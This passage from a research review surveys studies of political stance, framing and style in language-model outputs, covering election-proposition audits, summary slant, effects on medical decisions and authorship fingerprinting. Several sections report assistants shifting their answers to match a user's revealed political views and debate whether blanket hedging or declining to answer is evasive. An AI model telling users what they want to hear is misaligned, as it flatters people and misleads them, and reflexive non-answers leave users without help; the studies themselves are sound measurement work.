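The distinction between hedged and unhedged stances is the least reliable part of these results. On 500 responses labelled by people, the classifier scored 0.77 on macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that weights all categories equally, with a maximum of 1). Ignoring the difference between "only" and "mostly" raised this to 0.88. The rule also misses a consistent stance if the hedging varies. It would assign no default stance to a model that wrote 45% of its texts only in favour and 45% mostly in favour, although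 90% of the texts took the same side.

### The 2026 Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method to six models before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They used 107 propositions, mostly from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and 77 templates translated into Swedish. Combined with three framings, these gave 24,717 prompts per model, each run once at temperature 0.

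The table shows how many propositions had a majority category under the neutral framing.

| Model | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

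GPT was neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions, far more than any other model. When prompted for the case in favour, it supported the proposition in 83% of its texts, and when prompted for the case against, it opposed the proposition in 98%. Its neutrality is therefore a default that users can easily override. Across all the models, only 0.9% of responses were refusals.

The other models' support for the propositions is harder to interpret. No model wrote most of its texts against any proposition, even though some propositions conflict. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). The wording of the prompts could explain this. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which assumes that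 it should. Models that wrote in favour may simply have been following the prompt, in which case GPT's neutral texts departed from it.

Comparisons with political parties are similarly uncertain. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a neutral model would score as distant from every party, because the parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all the texts, and people had not yet finished checking a sample of its labels.

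### Prompts that carry a stance

Averaging over templates removes the effects of individual templates but not an effect that all the prompts share. Chalkidis (2026) examined this problem in *Templated or fully synthetic?* by comparing templated prompts with synthetic ones, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from a detailed description of each topic and stance, with real user messages as examples. Each method produced 2,700 prompts on six topics, covering requests for writing, information and opinions. When three people ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them, the synthetic prompts did about as well as real ones (average ranks of 1.26 and 1.25), while the templated prompts did worse (1.53).

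Three models from other developers then rated the responses of GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from 1 to 5 between two opposing positions. The lean was the average rating minus 3, so it ranged from −2 to +2. On climate change, neutral templated requests for information produced a lean of −1.63, close to the end of the scale that favours urgent action. Neutral synthetic requests produced a lean of −0.39.

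Chalkidis attributes the difference to the phrase that fills the blank in a template. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. The phrase for the war in Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". Across the 18 combinations of topic and task with neutral prompts, the distance from neutral averaged 0.48 for templated prompts and 0.07 for synthetic ones. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference between the methods. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

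This is strong evidence that the two kinds of prompt give different results, but it doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. Real messages were too few and too unevenly spread to provide a third estimate. The synthetic prompts may also give a model less reason to take a side. One of them asked how media in different countries were covering "the war" (it was later edited to specify which war), and a descriptive answer to that would count as neutral. The Swedish prompt about the euro has the same weakness more obviously. Chalkidis also wrote his own phrases to fill the blanks, so the size of the gap can't be applied directly to the estimates by Röttger and colleagues.

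A prompt can also leave no room for neutrality. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that nine models almost always took a side on 24 issues, mostly international disputes, but many of the prompts asked which side was justified and listed two countries to choose from. In 118 of 216 model-issue pairs, the model's stance stayed the same under every prompting method tested. The language of the prompt had the most influence. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

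### Answers that follow the user

The prompts discussed so far contained no information about the user. In ordinary use, assistants often have some, and their answers may depend on it. Timoneda tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations, using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. The users revealed this identity in small talk, through opinions on the topic, without naming a party. They then asked the assistant for its view and pressed it twice for a direct answer. Because the identity was randomly assigned, any systematic differences in the answers come from it.

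Timoneda describes an assistant's behaviour as a policy:

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

The policy gives the probability that the assistant engages with the question (e), takes a certain stance (s) and conveys something indirectly (τ), for example through the wording of a refusal. All three can depend on the user's identity u and the topic t. If the assistant treats everyone alike, they do not depend on u.

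On abortion, the assistants behaved in very different ways:

- GPT-5.5 engaged with all users and moved its answer towards each user's view.
- Gemma 4, an open model from Google, declined to take a position with almost everyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, but its answers did not move towards their views.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users and gave centrist answers to liberal ones.

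Each combination of assistant, topic and identity had 50 conversations, so the margin of error on Claude's 35% is about 13 percentage points. That is too small to explain the difference from other users, to whom Claude gave almost no answers.

An average stance score can hide most of the differences in how assistants respond. On a 0-to-10 scale of support for abortion rights, one assistant might give everyone a balanced answer while another argued for abortion rights with liberals and against them with conservatives, and both could average 5. A third that always declined to answer would also average 5 if the auditor scored refusals at the midpoint, as many do.

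The refusal rates in this audit cannot be compared with those in the other studies, because Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. Anthropic counts only responses that decline to help, and the Swedish study classified balanced texts as neutral. A model that answered every question with the arguments on both sides would have a refusal rate of 0% by Anthropic's definition and 100% by Timoneda's.

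All six assistants accommodated the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion wasn't due to an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, every assistant except Grok held the same position for all users. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

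Chalkidis found one-sided accommodation in GPT 5.4 mini too, but in a different political direction. When asked for information or opinions, the model moved considerably towards the views of users who favoured more immigration and stayed close to neutral with most of those who wanted less. In writing tasks it generally followed the user's side, as a user who asks for a one-sided essay would expect.

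An audit's design affects which behaviours it can detect. GPT Chat Latest was mostly neutral when it wrote about Swedish propositions for an anonymous user, while GPT-5.5 mirrored users who had revealed their views on abortion and pressed for an answer. The versions, languages and tasks all differ, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the user's identity. Still, a test with anonymous prompts could not have found the mirroring. Paired prompts could also miss it, because a model that told each side what it wanted to hear, at equal length and with equally good evidence, would score 100% for even-handedness.

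### Whether balance is fairness or evasion

Anthropic argues that balance respects users, because a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to engage with the other, interferes with their ability to form their own judgments. With so many users, a slight lean that nobody would notice in one conversation could influence millions of people in the same direction. The company therefore wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to give the best case for most viewpoints on request. It pursues this through Claude's system prompt and character training, which rewards responses that fit a chosen set of traits.

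Critics object that a balanced reply can avoid the question. Phan and colleagues count uniform caution as a failure, since a model that hedges everything treats both sides alike without helping either. Their list of manipulative techniques includes false balance, which gives a fringe view the same weight as a consensus, and the selective use of "nuance" to block an inconvenient conclusion. Chalkidis argues that presenting two positions as equally weighted is itself a choice with consequences. Timoneda similarly regards neutrality as an explicit position on how to handle political speech.

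Symmetrical tone and helpfulness can conflict. When Phan's group added Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, the score for symmetrical tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The fall is partly due to how helpfulness was measured, because the judge treats hedging as unhelpful. Someone who thinks an answer on abortion should contain both sides would not agree that the model had become less helpful. The trained Qwen model improved on both scores, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

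Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies the request. A user who wants a persuasive essay for a debating class didn't ask for the other side's arguments, and including them makes the essay worse. People's values differ on whether abortion is wrong, so a fair account of the main positions is a reasonable answer to that question, though not the only one. If a user asks whether humans are warming the climate, giving both sides equal space misrepresents the evidence.

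The opposing-perspectives score combines requests to argue a position with requests to assess the evidence for one, so a score of 46% is not in itself better or worse than 35%. Scoring each type of task separately would show whether a model adds counterarguments mainly where they help to answer the question, and scoring each political side separately would show whether it applies the same standard to both.

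## Comparing sources with the summaries models write

When a user asks for an opinion or an essay, the model chooses the facts as well as the emphasis. It has less freedom in a summary, because the source supplies the facts. If the emphasis consistently shifts in one direction across summaries of thousands of articles, the cause is probably the model or the instructions a product adds. But every summary leaves something out, so summarising itself may cause some of the shift. Human summaries of the same articles would separate these causes, but few studies include them.

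### Two kinds of frame

Suppose a source says: "Of 200 patients who had the new operation, 180 were alive a year later. The hospital began offering it in March, and the waiting list has since doubled." Here are two accurate summaries:

- "The hospital's new operation has a one-year survival rate of 90%."
- "One patient in ten dies within a year of the hospital's new operation, and the waiting list has doubled."

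"90% survive" and "10% die" are equivalence frames, which state the same fact in logically interchangeable terms. Only the second summary mentions the waiting list. This is a difference in emphasis framing, which highlights some facts and plays down or omits others. Arithmetic can confirm that two equivalence frames match, but there is no rule for how much space a summary should give the waiting list.

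*JANUS* (2026) measures wording by comparing each sentence with the fact it reports. A judge model scores a sentence 1 if its wording serves a stated institutional goal better than a neutral statement of the fact would, −1 if worse, and 0 otherwise. Hedging bad news counts as serving the goal, so a hedge can also be a frame. The scores cover only the facts a text mentions, so omissions need to be counted separately.

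### The drift to the centre

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on news articles labelled left, centre or right. The models first rated 12,000 articles, a third from each group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it matched the label only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All five commercial models used "centre" too often, and three of the four open models did so to a lesser extent.

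The models then summarised 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens each, under four instructions: be faithful to the article, write as a centrist, lean left, or lean right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled every summary. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the label of the original article.

| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
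|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 97.4 | 84.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 95.2 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 95.2 | 51.9 | 32.4 |

The open models produced a recognisably right-leaning summary only 7–17% of the time. When a summary missed its target slant, Gemini usually labelled it "centre" and rarely the opposite slant. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse. They suggest that cautious safety training causes it, and that Grok 4 is the exception because its developer tries to avoid needless refusals. They did not test this explanation, and some of the small models may be poor at writing in a given slant.

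The left and right columns also measure how well a model follows an instruction, so the faithful column is the best guide to what the model tends to do.

### Whether the scorer produces the drift

Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the nine models that rated the original articles, and like the other commercial models it favoured "centre". Its published kappa was 0.205, which with three equally common labels means it matched the reference label on about 47% of articles. Summaries that perfectly preserved each article's slant would therefore also score about 47%. The commercial models' summaries scored 41–44%, so most of their apparent failure to preserve slant could come from Gemini's scoring. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ, and two sets of ratings can match the reference equally often with different mixes of labels.

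The differences between models are harder to attribute to the scorer, Gemini. It labelled 83% of Grok's right-leaning summaries as right-leaning, so it can detect such a slant when it is strong enough. DeepSeek's summaries for the same task were evidently milder, or their slant was harder for Gemini to detect.

A study using a different scorer found nearly the opposite. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models combine several articles on one event, including at least one each from left, centre and right outlets. They labelled the output with a small classifier trained on political news, and found too little centrist content and too much partisan content. The two studies don't refute each other, because the tasks differed and one of the measures in the 2026 paper applied the classifier to single sentences, which give it little context. But neither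 study establishes a general drift to the centre.

Models used to score framing may also be influenced by it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording Chinese headlines changed how misleading and how severe four model families judged the news to be.

### Summaries in web browsers

Better evidence of a drift comes from products that people use. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues used the summarisers built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet to summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. A language model labelled the political slant of the articles and the summaries. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one.

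Random labelling errors would also move some slanted articles towards neutral, but they would move about as many the other way. The published rates imply that, per browser, about 1,650 slanted articles became less slanted and about 440 neutral articles became slanted. Random errors can't explain a ratio of almost four to one. A scorer that finds less slant in short texts could still contribute to the shift, and so could dropping loaded adjectives when space is short, as human editors often do.

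Neither of those explains why the browsers differ, since all three summarised the same articles and had the same scorer. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome toned down 28% and 30% respectively, and Comet 19% and 21%. These figures measure the products' dispositions, which may differ from those of the underlying models.

All three browsers also toned down praise of Republicans (41.2% of such articles on average) more often than criticism of them (22.6%). For Democrats, the rates were almost equal. Xia and colleagues suggest that articles may express praise and criticism differently, for example if praise depends more on wording that a summary drops. The gap would then come from the sources, so unequal rates don't by themselves show that a summariser favours a party.

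The comparison assumes that a summary's facts all come from its source, which is also only approximately true. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% could not be verified against it. Most of the errors the researchers examined came from loose wording or added background.

### When people summarise the same articles

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared summaries by 27 systems, none newer than 2024, with one-sentence summaries people had written of the same BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation. In one case, the human summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

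People framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of those on health and science. The larger models, such as GPT-4, often exceeded both rates. A model can add more framing and still drift to the political centre, because a phrase like "a growing scandal" adds an interpretation without taking a party's side.

The rates are estimates. Three OpenAI models voted on each of the 15,499 summaries, and an expert checked 320. Of the summaries that the jury called framed, the expert agreed on 77.8%. Of those that it called unframed, the expert considered 16.3% framed. Pastorino and Moosavi replaced each vote with the matching percentage and averaged:

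framing rate = 0.778 · p + 0.163 · (1 − p)

Here p is the share of summaries that the jury called framed. The correction assumes that the jury makes the same errors with every system, which may not hold if fluent writing influences the jury. Longer summaries were slightly more likely to count as framed. Systems fine-tuned on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions, which suggests that training on plainer summaries can reduce framing.

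### Changes of sentiment

A summary can also sound more positive or negative than its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's for 14.5–34.5% of reviews and 21.9–26.2% of interviews. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-mini, are now mainly of historical interest.

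These totals include changes in both directions. Separating them gives a different picture, shown here as percentages of all summaries.

| Model | Reviews: towards neutral | Reviews: away from neutral | Interviews: towards neutral | Interviews: away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
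| Phi-3-mini | 28.1 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 9.9 |

When summarising reviews, the models consistently moved towards neutral, mostly by toning down praise. With interviews, changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out for three of the four models, as they would if many came from a classifier that labelled text inconsistently. The changes in interviews are therefore weaker evidence of a disposition than those in reviews, even though their total was higher.

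Individual cases can be hard to judge. One reviewer called a tablet fun and fast but complained about its storage and battery. GPT-3.5's summary kept the complaints and dropped most of the praise, which changed the label from neutral to negative. But the reviewer was returning the tablet, so the negative label may have been closer to their verdict than the neutral one.

Telling Llama 3 8B to preserve the sentiment made little difference. The rate of sentiment changes went from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews. Either instructions do little to curb the tendency, or much of the measured change was labelling error, which no instruction to the summariser could remove. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) provides independent evidence that models have difficulty undoing framing. Models from three families preserved the facts of reworded news much better than they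 restored the original presentation, even when they recognised what had changed.

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues is the closest test with newer systems. The browsers wrote more neutral summaries for 34.8% of negative articles and negative summaries for 8.8% of neutral ones. They toned down anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added it to 2.3% of the others. They changed fear less consistently, reducing it in 21.2% of fearful articles and adding it to 11.7% of the rest.

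### Headlines about one false claim

A headline has less room than a summary, so the choice of emphasis matters more. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) collected articles from 14 outlets across the political spectrum about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They then asked five models for headlines, using 12 versions of the prompt.

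Of the generated headlines, 53.3% stated that the claim was false, 28.2% discredited it indirectly (for example by calling it "debunked") and 18.5% did neither. This last group includes headlines that never repeated the claim, such as one about a mayor's response to a growing Haitian population. The share that did neither was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. A keyword program assigned the categories, and its labels matched human labels 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

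The models significantly strengthened the original headline's partisan lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. These figures can't show whether the models drifted towards the centre, because the study only had categories for amplifying, preserving or reversing the lean, and none for softening it. The clearest shared tendency was that all five models named the Haitians' ethnicity more often than the original headlines did and used the word "migrant" less often. The study covered a single news event, so we can't tell whether models generally name ethnic groups more often than editors do.

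### When a model's wording changes a decision

None of these studies measured how the framing affected readers. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they explained any change.

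Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so the analyses helped overall. Averaged over the models, participants changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. The rate was 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for a small Llama variant.

One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing was fine, but switched when the analysis mentioned possible "undiagnosed hearing loss". Cheng and colleagues link this to loss aversion, the tendency to give potential losses more weight than equal gains. Another participant abandoned a correct answer after fixing on a phrase about the cell cycle. The researchers link this to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to one prominent piece of information. The most common pattern, in 58.9% of the coded explanations, was authority bias, where participants deferred to the model as an expert.

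Participants' deference to the model is weak evidence about the effect of its wording. A participant who gets fewer than half the questions right has good reason to defer to GPT-5.1, which got 86.7% right. Participants also gave their reasons after learning the correct answer, so hindsight may have influenced what they said. More importantly, no participants read the same information in plainer words for comparison. Participants were more likely to abandon a right answer when the model's own answer was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%), so some of the harm came from the content.

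### How the harm is defined

Cheng and colleagues define rhetorical misalignment by comparing a reader's actual decisions with the best use of the same information. A doctor chooses between a treatment, which can succeed or fail, and a safe default with a payoff of 0. If ℓ is the way a model puts its information into words, the loss is

L(ℓ) = R*(ℓ) − R(ℓ)

where R* is the average payoff for a perfectly rational reader and R is the average payoff for the actual reader. There is rhetorical misalignment when L is above 0.

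For example, suppose success is worth 10 and failure −10, and the treatment works for 40% of patients. Without more information, treating everyone would average −2 per patient, so a rational doctor treats nobody. The model then identifies half of the patients as having a 70% chance of success and the other half as having a 10% chance. Treating only the first half averages 2 across all patients. If alarming wording leads doctors to treat only half of those suitable, the average is 1 and the loss is 1. If enthusiastic wording leads them to treat everyone, the average is −2 and the loss is 4, so patients are worse off than they would have been without the model.

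A weakness of this definition is that L(ℓ) can be positive even for the plainest text, because a biased reader may decide badly however the model words it. Comparing R for the model's text with R for a neutral version of the same facts would isolate the effect of the wording.

The researchers partly addressed this in a simulation. They gave every model the same neutral list of facts and had DeepSeek V3.1 play both a rational reader and a reader with common biases. The two readers' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points for the five larger models, but the biased reader did 3 to 6 points worse for the three small ones. When the models chose their own facts, the biased reader also did 1 to 4 points worse with the larger models. For capable models, the choice of facts may therefore matter more than the wording, though this evidence comes from simulated readers.

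Even with the shared list, the rational reader's accuracy ranged from 75% to 94% depending on which model wrote the text. Wording alone shouldn't affect a rational reader, so some models probably dropped or distorted facts, or recommended different answers. That undermines the claim that the simulation isolates the effect of language.

Cheng and colleagues also illustrate framing with "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects", which they present as the same data. These are different facts, because a patient can both improve and have adverse effects, or do neither. A model that replaced one with the other would change the information as well as the frame.

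### From news to other kinds of text

Models that mute anger in news may not do so in advice or medical text. The older models already behaved differently with reviews and interviews, and the task can matter even more than the material. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays about self-driving cars increased positive wording by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, whereas human revisers changed little. The browsers, in contrast, mostly toned down the emotion in news.

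Whether a shift helps the reader also depends on the text. A reader may prefer a summary that leaves out the anger in a political article, but a patient could be harmed by one that softens a drug warning. Researchers could test whether a model has one framing preference or several by having it summarise news reports, medical leaflets and requests for advice, then comparing its summaries with those written by people who know the subject.

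## Comparing human and model text

Essays, stories and advice leave more room than summaries for a model's own habits. To find these habits, researchers collect a large set of texts written on the same prompts or topics. They then either train a classifier to identify which model wrote each text, or count specific features, such as rhetorical questions, and compare the rates with those in human writing of the same kind.

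If all the models share a habit, such as ending essays with three adjectives, it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, but comparing their essays with human essays would reveal it.

### Guessing which model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five assistants from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each assistant and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

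Such accuracy can come from combining several habits, none of them strong. Suppose one assistant uses the word "overall" in 60% of its replies and another in 20%. Someone who guesses the first assistant when the word appears and the second otherwise will be right 70% of the time. With ten independent cues of this strength, the best guess is right 91% of the time.

To locate the cues, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries.

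| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

In the table, replies with shuffled words were identified almost as accurately as paraphrases and translations, even though shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. The results therefore don't support Sun and colleagues' inference, drawn from the paraphrases and translations, that meaning matters more than exact wording. Vocabulary and content each carry enough information to identify most replies. A paraphrase also keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, both of which may be habits. Length and layout explain little of the result. Accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%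 when the researchers told four smaller models to write at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text.

### How far a fingerprint carries

A model's fingerprint is the set of regularities that identify its writing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well fingerprints hold when the prompts or language change. Their classifier identified eight models from different families with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was simpler than the one in the 2025 study and was trained on about 640 prompts, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

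When the researchers trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy varied more by type of task. Within one of the sets, it was 95.3% for arguments and advice and 87.8% for creative writing, but only 35.9% for rewriting a given text and 39.4% for combining sources. A model writing an essay on an open question can choose its examples, structure and tone, most of which are already set when it rewrites a given text.

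Fingerprints carried over poorly between languages. A classifier combining several kinds of features scored 19.7–39.0% when trained in one language (English, Persian or Chinese) and tested in another. Modarres and colleagues conclude that representations of meaning transfer most reliably, but the ordinary version of these outperformed simple measures of layout, length and punctuation in only three of the six training–test language pairs. A second version scored 45–59%, but it requires replies from all eight candidates to the same prompt, which an investigator with a single text wouldn't have.

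The study also included three cases of distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The classifier distinguished students from their teachers with 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The students therefore wrote differently from their teachers, but measuring how much of the teachers' style they inherited would require comparing them with similar models that had other teachers.

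Sun and colleagues come closer to testing inheritance. They fine-tuned two models on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. The models' styles had evidently converged on that of the shared training text.

Attribution shows that models differ consistently in how they write, but not what purpose the differences serve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often opened with phrases such as "according to the text". That could be an empty formula or a useful way to separate the source's claims from the model's own, and the classifier would be equally accurate either way. A classifier also has to pick one of its candidates even when none of them wrote the text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's replies to ChatGPT.

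### Groups of three, questions and performed hesitancy

Counts of named features are easier to interpret. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by experts, from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, with 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model essay answered a question based on the topic of an expert essay. A language model then labelled ten rhetorical devices and several markers of certainty or doubt.

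The clearest differences involved three of these:

- A tricolon is a group of three parallel units, as in "The plan is simple, fair and affordable."
- An erotema is a rhetorical question, which asserts something in the form of a question, as in "Who would object to clean water?"
- Performed hesitancy sounds uncertain without giving a reason for doubt, as in "This is a deeply complex issue with no easy answers." A genuine marker gives a source or a degree of confidence, as in "According to two small trials, the drug may shorten the illness."

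The models' essays were longer, averaging 104.7 sentences against 92.8 for the experts and 96.7 for the non-experts, so the table also gives rates per 100 sentences. For tricolons and rhetorical questions, these rates are the average counts divided by the average lengths.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Tricolons per 100 sentences | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
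| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Rhetorical questions per 100 sentences | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |

The models used nearly twice as many tricolons per essay as the experts, but only about a third more per sentence than the non-experts. Individual essays also varied widely. If the counts follow bell curves, a random model essay contains more tricolons than a random expert essay about 75% of the time, so one essay full of tricolons is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

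The models were no more rhetorical overall than the experts, but they preferred different devices. Tricolons, rhetorical questions and self-corrections ("or rather, …") together averaged 9.6 per essay for the models and 9.7 for the experts, and the other seven devices showed no significant differences. The ten devices examined did not include the "not X but Y" construction that many readers associate with chatbots.

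Bakhshi also combines the markers of doubt into a ratio:

γ = ε_g / (ε_p + 1)

Here ε_g is the number of genuine markers per sentence and ε_p the number of performed ones. On this measure, the models (0.217) fall between the experts (0.267) and the non-experts (0.172). But the 1 added to prevent division by zero is far larger than ε_p, so performed hesitancy barely affects the result. A plain ratio of the group averages puts the models last, with about two genuine markers for each performed one, compared with about three among non-experts and about five among experts.

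These figures are harder to interpret because the models were instructed to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the magazine writers were not. Bakhshi suggests that the request for honesty probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it if models responded by adding that the matter "remains an open question". About 24% of the model essays ended without resolving the question, compared with 2.7% of the expert ones. Only a second set of essays, written without that instruction, could show which effect it had. The instruction is less likely to explain the tricolons, since it doesn't call for them.

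The labels are also uncertain. Bakhshi did not formally check the labelling model against human coders, and the model classified markers of doubt one sentence at a time. It could therefore label "It depends on how one defines causation" as performed even if the next sentence gave the definitions. The measures don't test whether a claim was true or well supported, so they can't show that a hedge was unjustified.

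Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models on the combined scores, and concluded that the pattern comes from language models in general. With only 13 essays from Claude and 12 from Gemini, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference between those two. The attribution studies, which used far more text and more features, found that models are easy to tell apart.

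### Which features hold across registers

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news. The researchers gave seven open models a prompt built from background information about each human text, such as its topic or headline. They cut every text at about 400 tokens so that length could not explain any differences between human and model text.

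To measure the overall distance between human and model texts, they used the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(h, h′) + mean k(m, m′) − 2 · mean k(h, m)

The function k scores how similar the features of two texts are, h and h′ are human texts, and m and m′ are model texts. The distance is above zero if texts resemble others from their own group more than texts from the other group. Two samples of human texts from the same register were at most about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every register, and the distances were largest in conversation.

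Some individual differences appeared almost everywhere, and others in only one or two registers.

| Feature | Example | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Long words | "utilise" for "use" | Longer words in all five registers |
| Nominalisations | "the implementation of the plan" | More, except in the Qwen models' stories |
| Present participle clauses | "Opening the door, she …" | More, except in the Qwen models' stories |
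| Adjectives before nouns | "a clear answer" | More, except in the Qwen models' stories |
| Past tense | "she walked" | Less, except in two small models' stories |
| Split infinitives | "to fully explain" | More in academic writing |
| Pied-piping | "the house in which" | More in conversation |

Most of the features that hold across registers are typical of dense, informational prose, so the gap between human and model text is largest in casual conversation. Most of the exceptions occurred in stories, perhaps because some models depart from their default style when asked for fiction.

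The Qwen models came closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt made some models' text more human-like, but brought none within the human range. In every register except conversation, the models' texts tended to differ less from one another than the human texts did.

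Prompts can also affect how well a model separates registers. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared college essays with Wikipedia entries, using the frequencies of 27 common words such as "the" and "not". On the main dimension of variation, human essays and entries differed clearly. Essays and entries by ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, were indistinguishable from each other under one prompt but differed significantly under another. Researchers using only the first prompt would have concluded that the model could hardly adapt. Nieth and colleagues checked several prompts only for conversation, where the ranking of the models did not change.

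Cutting texts at 400 tokens removes many endings, so a study that does this may miss some of a model's most recognisable habits. When Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on heavily altered text, it identified the model in 27% of cases from the last 50 words alone and in about 22% from the first 50.

### When a model edits a person's draft

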